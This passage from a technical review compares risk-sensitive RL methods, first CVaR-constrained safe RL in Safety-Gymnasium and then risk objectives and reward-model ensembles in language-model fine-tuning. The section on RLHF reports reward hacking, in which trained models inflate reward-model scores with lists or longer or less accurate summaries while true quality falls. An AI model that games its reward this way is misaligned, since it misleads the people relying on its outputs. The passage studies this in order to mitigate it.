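The designer's budget applies to the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, but a critic such as WCSAC's estimates the discounted cost from the current state onward. The two can differ greatly. With γ = 0.99, a run of 100 unsafe steps that begins at step 500, each with a cost of 1, has a discounted cost of about 0.4 at the start of the episode.

Yang and colleagues convert the episode budget into a discounted one. If costs arrived evenly, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps would become about 2.5. Measured from the start of the episode, the late run of unsafe steps appears to be within this limit, although its true cost is four times the episode budget. An agent that was unsafe for only the first three steps would have a discounted cost of 2.97 and appear to exceed the limit.

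Averaging the estimates over all the states in an episode, as WCSAC does for its multiplier, removes most of this dependence on timing but can miss a high cost in the worst episodes. Suppose the agent drives through a new layout of obstacles in each episode and sees all of it from the start. Nine layouts in ten are harmless, and the tenth always leads to a cost of 100. No randomness remains once the layout is known, so a perfect critic's CVaR equals the mean. This CVaR, averaged over states, is 0 in the harmless layouts and about 10 in the dangerous one, or about 1 overall. That is below 2.5, so λ falls even though the CVaR of an episode's cost is 100.

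Zhang and Weng also average CVaR over starting states, and argue that this is the cautious choice. Their argument applies to the average of the costs from different starting states, but a real episode has only one starting state, so its cost follows a mixture of the separate distributions. As with RACER's mixture of critics, the CVaR of that mixture is at least as bad as the average of the separate CVaRs. In the example with ten layouts, their measure would be 10, while the true CVaR is 100.

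A critic that looks only ahead also ignores costs already incurred. It gives a robot that has used 24 of its 25 permitted unsafe steps the same estimate as one that has used none. The remedy of Jiang and colleagues, adding the accumulated cost to the state, supplies this missing information, much as a threshold does for an agent that maximises static CVaR. One version of their penalty charges only for the part of an episode's cost above the budget, which also controls the tail because

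CVaR_α(C) ≤ d + E[(C − d)₊]/α

If the cost budget is 25, and episodes exceed it by 0.5 on average (counting episodes within budget as zero), then CVaR at 0.1, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, is at most 30.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, address the problem through the multiplier. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, penalises the actor for the CVaR that a quantile critic predicts, as WCSAC does, but sets λ from the actual costs of recent episodes:

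λ ← max{0, λ + η (CVaR of recent episode costs − d)}

λ still rises if the critic underestimates the tail. In the example where one episode in ten costs 100, a record of the last ten episodes includes a costly one 65 per cent of the time. The measured CVaR at 0.1 is then 100, and λ rises by 75η. Otherwise λ falls by 25η, so it rises on average, whereas a multiplier based on the mean would fall. But the actor's penalty still uses discounted costs from the current state, so a higher λ makes the agent more cautious without correcting the critic's estimate of which actions lead to the worst episodes.

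Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. It had the lowest cost, or tied for it, on all six tasks with a speed limit but on only one of the four navigation tasks. These figures are mean costs over 30 evaluation episodes per training run, so they do not show whether SL-SAC reduced the tail it was designed to control. In a separate driving simulator with a very strict cost limit of 0.1, every method stayed above the limit, though SL-SAC had the lowest average cost.

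### Tail costs of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly by running each trained policy for 100 new episodes of up to 1,000 steps, without random exploration, and averaging the cost of the worst ten. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the budget of 25.

Their first experiment covered five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost, on three navigation tasks in which a simple robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. None of the nine combinations they report was tail-safe. The tail costs ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The results on PointGoal1, where they tested all five algorithms, were:

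| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO was safe on average but unsafe in the tail. The other four policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost, as did every policy on the other two tasks. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the algorithms failed to meet the limit they were trained for. Better training might have reduced the violations, since in experiments by Keswani and colleagues SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of about 20 on PointGoal1, although with a lower return.

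### Stronger limits on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and repeated two of them on PointButton1, with 38 training runs in all:

- A critic predicts whether the agent will enter a hazard. The agent maximises its return where the critic predicts safety and otherwise tries to avoid the hazard.
- The agent's state includes the unspent share of the budget, and a penalty replaces the reward once the agent has overspent.
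- The multiplier depends on the worst of the last ten training episodes, or on their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A critic with 32 quantiles predicts the tail cost of each action, and the multiplier again depends on the tail of actual episode costs.

As the constraints became stronger, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while CVaR at 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. None of the policies evaluated after training was tail-safe. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the agent has to go to complete the task, so penalising them also discourages useful behaviour.

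This could explain the loss of return but not the persistent tail. The hazards in PointGoal1 do not move, so an agent that gave up on the task and stopped in a clear spot would incur no further cost, while one that stopped inside a hazard would incur cost at every remaining step. In Tetteh and Fleming's plots of individual episodes, which come from a different algorithm, the highest-cost navigation episodes built up their cost over long stretches, which is consistent with agents stopping inside hazards. The failure may therefore lie in training rather than in a conflict between safety and reward. Each setting was also run only once, so chance may have played a part.

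### OQ-SAC and its components

Tetteh and Fleming's controller, OQ-SAC, adapts ORAC and keeps its optimistic exploration. It trains its actor to maximise the estimated return minus λ times the tail cost. Three critics, each with 16 quantiles, estimate that cost, and the penalty averages the four highest quantiles, which corresponds to CVaR at 0.25. A quarter of the critics' training data comes from the highest-cost tenth of stored steps.

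They compared it with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward by moving but has a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Most results are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Return, OQ-SAC | CVaR at 0.1, OQ-SAC | Return, SAC-Lagrangian | CVaR at 0.1, SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
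| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a CVaR of 28.3. OQ-SAC was not tail-safe on any navigation task. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, even though it limits only the mean cost.

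The CVaR penalty does not appear to be the reason for OQ-SAC's success. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the mean cost, the agent was still tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks tested. On Hopper its average return was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method, although returns varied widely between runs. The agent also stayed tail-safe on both tasks when they removed only the optimistic exploration, but they did not remove both components at once. The mean-cost version also kept the extra training on high-cost steps, which can lead the agent to overestimate how common costs are and so make it more cautious.

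Training SAC-Lagrangian with a lower limit on mean cost also produced tail-safe policies, as the bound on CVaR suggests it should. The limit was 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. Each result comes from a single run, and the return on HalfCheetah was 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868.

OQ-SAC's fixed multiplier may matter more than its other components. Tetteh and Fleming set λ between 20 and 30 on the locomotion tasks and between 0.06 and 0.15 on the navigation tasks, and did not change it during training. The budget therefore does not appear in the training objective, and the agent relies on a well-chosen λ to meet it. This makes OQ-SAC closer to a fixed penalty than to a constrained method. On HalfCheetah, several of the seven λ values they tried gave tail-safe policies with returns near 2,900. In a single run on Ant with an adaptive λ, the final policy was tail-safe but had a return of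 −628.

The comparison with other algorithms also depends on how well the other algorithms were trained. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on HalfCheetah was 308 in this study, but about 7 in the experiments by Keswani and colleagues. Tetteh and Fleming chose OQ-SAC's λ for each task, but used a fixed λ of 5 for their version of WCSAC on all four locomotion tasks. That version was tail-safe in every run only on HalfCheetah and Ant.

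### Why locomotion was easier

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that an agent can control the cost of its worst episodes when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. Over 200 episodes each, one OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and another in 99.5 per cent of episodes on Walker2d, both with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns.

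This describes success more than it explains it, because if a tenth or more of a policy's episodes exceed the budget, the average of the worst tenth does too. Every tail-safe policy must therefore be within budget in more than 90 per cent of episodes. To predict whether the tail cost of a new task can be controlled, a designer would need to know how often safe, well-rewarded episodes are possible, not how often a particular trained agent produces them.

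The two groups of tasks also differ in several ways. In the locomotion tasks the agent can avoid all cost by moving a little more slowly, whereas in the navigation tasks it must find a way around hazards in a new layout each time. The only tasks on which any method controlled the cost of the worst episodes were locomotion tasks, so the results don't show which difference matters.

To vary one factor alone, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number and λ fixed at 0.06:

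| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost rose with the number of hazards, except in the run with two. In that run, the agent achieved nothing and stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the CVaR of 116.2 implies that the other six cost at least 177 on average. Even with a single hazard, which should rarely block the way to the goal, the agent was not tail-safe. A larger λ might have been enough in the single-hazard task, but the experiment used the same value for every task, so it does not show in which tasks the tail is uncontrollable and in which the penalty was too small.

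## Risk objectives and reward-model ensembles in language-model training

Researchers also apply risk measures and ensemble pessimism to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Adding a token has only one possible result, so answers to the same prompt differ only because the model picks tokens at random. A language model can therefore make its harmful answers rarer, unlike an agent on the bridge, which cannot change the probability of a collapse.

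The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, so a critic has to predict the score of an unfinished text. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, avoids this. As *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward R gets the weight

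(R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If all the answers to a prompt have the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Without a critic, there is no return distribution to learn, so researchers apply risk measures to the sampled answers and use ensembles of reward models.

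For maths and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, it usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which people chose the better one. If the reward model gives two answers scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the second is 1/(1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)). Training a language model on such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

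Training against a reward model also produces answers that score well without being good, known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as decision-making with a misspecified model, in which the reward model may fit the recorded choices but still misjudge the new answers that training produces. Applying CVaR to the scores does not help because CVaR averages only the lowest-scoring fraction of answers, and hacked answers score high.

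### The lowest score of several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose four models score an answer at 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the minimum is 1 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 0. If all five models score another answer at 1.5, it gets 1.5 under every rule. The mean therefore favours the first answer, and the two cautious rules favour the second.

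Taking the minimum across reward models makes sense only if their scores share a zero point, which preference data do not provide. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt leaves its predicted choices unchanged but effectively removes it from the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

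Coste and colleagues needed a true reward to detect reward hacking. Following earlier work, they used a larger reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and grade the final answers. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

The first tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the true score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The true score never fell as n grew under the two cautious rules, but it did fall with noisy labels when the ensemble's scores were simply averaged.

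When they trained the language model with PPO instead, the cautious rules reduced this decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for diverging from the original model eliminated it. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

These experiments leave out errors caused by bias in the labels, because the same model labelled the data and graded the answers. If human raters tend to prefer longer answers even when they are no better, every reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference.

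### Errors that reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five separate times. The resulting 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 new answers, they gave different answers the highest score more than half the time.

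Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, even when they were wrong. In a summarisation test with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like that of Coste and colleagues, and to 90 per cent with one whose members differed in pretraining. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as the cautious rules, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

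Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but about half of the model's answers were lists after training on the ensemble's mean score. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move answers so far from the data that all the reward models make the same mistake and no longer disagree. Only three of the five reward models raised lists to about half of answers when used alone, so training on the ensemble's minimum score instead of its mean might have limited this hack.

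*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why averaging reward models helps. It proves that a language model trained on a reward close to the true one also does well on the true reward, and derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges. But as with critics, averaging cannot remove errors that all the members share.

Even entirely different models may make the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers, including the one being trained, judged solutions to school maths problems. The reward was their average log-probability of answering "Yes". The trained model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

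This average was somewhat cautious, because a logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.29, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.68. The judges therefore probably came to share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that different seeds or models may not produce different errors under optimisation. It also reports a negative result, from three seeds, for using disagreement to choose new training data.

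Ensembles that save computation by sharing pretraining may make common errors worse, since Eisenstein and colleagues identified shared pretraining as a source of these errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three final layers led to about the same true reward as three separate networks. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small adapters, extra weights added to a shared network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers.

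### Training on the worst answers

When the reward is reliable but some answers are toxic, CVaR is more useful. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate a batch of answers to different prompts, train on the full batch at first, and gradually narrow it to the fraction α with the lowest returns. This schedule, adapted from CeSoR, and starting from a model already fine-tuned on positive text both help ensure that the agent learns from some successes.

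They tested the method, RA-RLHF, on completing hostile film reviews positively and toxic comments harmlessly. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better:

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

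The gains on the two toxicity tasks were several times the spread across three seeds. On film reviews, the spreads for GPT-2 overlapped, and the GPT-J result comes from one run. RA-RLHF also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews. Both models are small and old. The scores also do not measure the tail of the answers directly, because an average over difficult prompts can hide a rare vicious answer.

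*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose the degree of caution without retraining. The objective is the CVaR of the answers' scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. A second network predicts the threshold in the CVaR formula given earlier, separately for each prompt and α. With α = 0.1 and a threshold of 2, for example, an answer that scores 2 contributes 2 to the objective, while one that scores −10 contributes −118. Liu and colleagues report that, at sizes from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, a single model nearly matched models trained separately for each α. Building α into the model's weights controlled risk more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

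RA-RLHF chooses the worst answers from a mixed batch of prompts, so it concentrates more on difficult prompts than averaging CVaR over prompts would, although Liu and colleagues describe its objective as an average over prompts. Averaging CVaR over starting states similarly understated the losses from the one obstacle layout in ten that was dangerous.

### Rewarding the best of many answers

For problems with checkable answers, one success among many attempts can be enough. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never the other, while model B solves each problem in 40 per cent of attempts. Model A has the higher pass@1, 50 per cent against 40, but its pass@32 is still 50 per cent, while model B's is almost 100.

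Training on the average reward often raises pass@1 while making answers more alike, so pass@k stagnates or falls. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, therefore make the model risk-seeking. For each prompt, their algorithm, RS-GRPO, maximises

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

Here a positive β means risk-seeking, the opposite of its meaning in the entropic measure defined earlier. As β grows, the objective moves from the mean reward towards the maximum. At β = 2, a problem that the model solves in 10 per cent of attempts is worth 0.25 instead of 0.1. The weight of a sampled answer is

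(1/β) [ exp(βr) / (group mean of exp(βr)) − 1 ]

The table compares these weights at β = 2 with those of GRPO, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation as Jiang and colleagues do:

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO, correct / wrong | RS-GRPO, correct / wrong | Ratio of RS-GRPO to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 2.14 / −0.14 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.38 / −0.38 | 0.76 |
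| 15 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 0.03 / −0.43 | 0.46 |

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, RS-GRPO changes the weights on right and wrong answers in a group by the same factor. It therefore changes only how much each problem counts in training, with more emphasis on hard problems. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their weights are still zero.

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that ordinary training can make the best answer less likely when another answer is common and better than average. Suppose answers with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 have probabilities of 1, 79 and 20 per cent. With a learning rate of 1, one ordinary update lowers the best answer's probability to 0.95 per cent, while a risk-seeking update with β = 8 raises it to 1.04 per cent. But this explanation applies only when some answers earn intermediate rewards, and none did in their maths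 experiments. There, an ordinary update on a single problem already makes correct answers more likely overall, so the benefit more plausibly comes from the emphasis on hard problems.

The table shows averages over six sets of maths problems, in per cent:

| Model and training data | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
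| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

RS-GRPO improved pass@32 in every row with almost no loss in pass@1. However, it did not always make up for the diversity lost in training. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it did better than GRPO but did not beat the untrained model when k was large. A method that Mahdavi and colleagues designed specifically for pass@k had a higher pass@32 in the second row (51.0) but a lower pass@1 (26.2).

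The maximum reward is a sensible target only if the reward is reliable. A risk-seeking objective would give the most weight to the highest score from a learned reward model, and that score may be the largest overestimate.

*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion language models, which reveal a text over several rounds. It lets the risk-sensitive weight depend on how much of the text has been revealed.

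### Hard problems as the tail

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also wanted to preserve varied solutions but chose a risk-averse objective. They group problems into bundles of five and add up the rewards in each bundle, giving a score from 0 to 5. Training puts extra weight on the lowest fifth of bundle scores and ignores differences within the highest fifth.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.65 per cent pass@1 on six sets of hard maths problems, compared with 40.41 for GRPO and 43.87 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. The lead over DAPO is less reliable than it looks, because 1.67 of the 2.78 points come from solving three more problems across two sets that have only 30 problems each.

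In a separate test, Ren and colleagues reversed the objective to favour the highest bundle scores. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across outputs, fell sharply. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 52 to 54 per cent, compared with 56 for the risk-averse version.

This is consistent with the success of RS-GRPO, because both methods emphasise hard problems even though RS-GRPO is risk-seeking and the other method is risk-averse. The highest bundle scores come mostly from easy problems, so favouring them neglects the hard ones. RS-GRPO looks for the best answer to each problem separately, which gives more weight to hard problems.

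When every answer to a problem is wrong, bundling gives those answers weights that depend only on the other problems in their bundles, not on which wrong answer the model gave. Ren and colleagues say that this provides a learning signal, but the updates cancel out on average, so they add noise that may encourage exploration but no information about how to solve the problem. Bundling still raised average accuracy on two easier sets from 65.80 to 68.25 per cent.

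Limiting some of the training updates can also preserve variety, without changing the risk objective. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and reports gains in both average accuracy and pass@k. Under standard GRPO, more problems ended up either always solved or never solved than with these limits.

Entropy alone is a poor measure of useful variety. Jiang and colleagues found that entropy did not rise consistently with β, even though larger values of β led the model to solve more of the training problems at least once. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) questions the common assumption that higher entropy means better exploration, because a model can vary its reasoning without producing more valid solutions.
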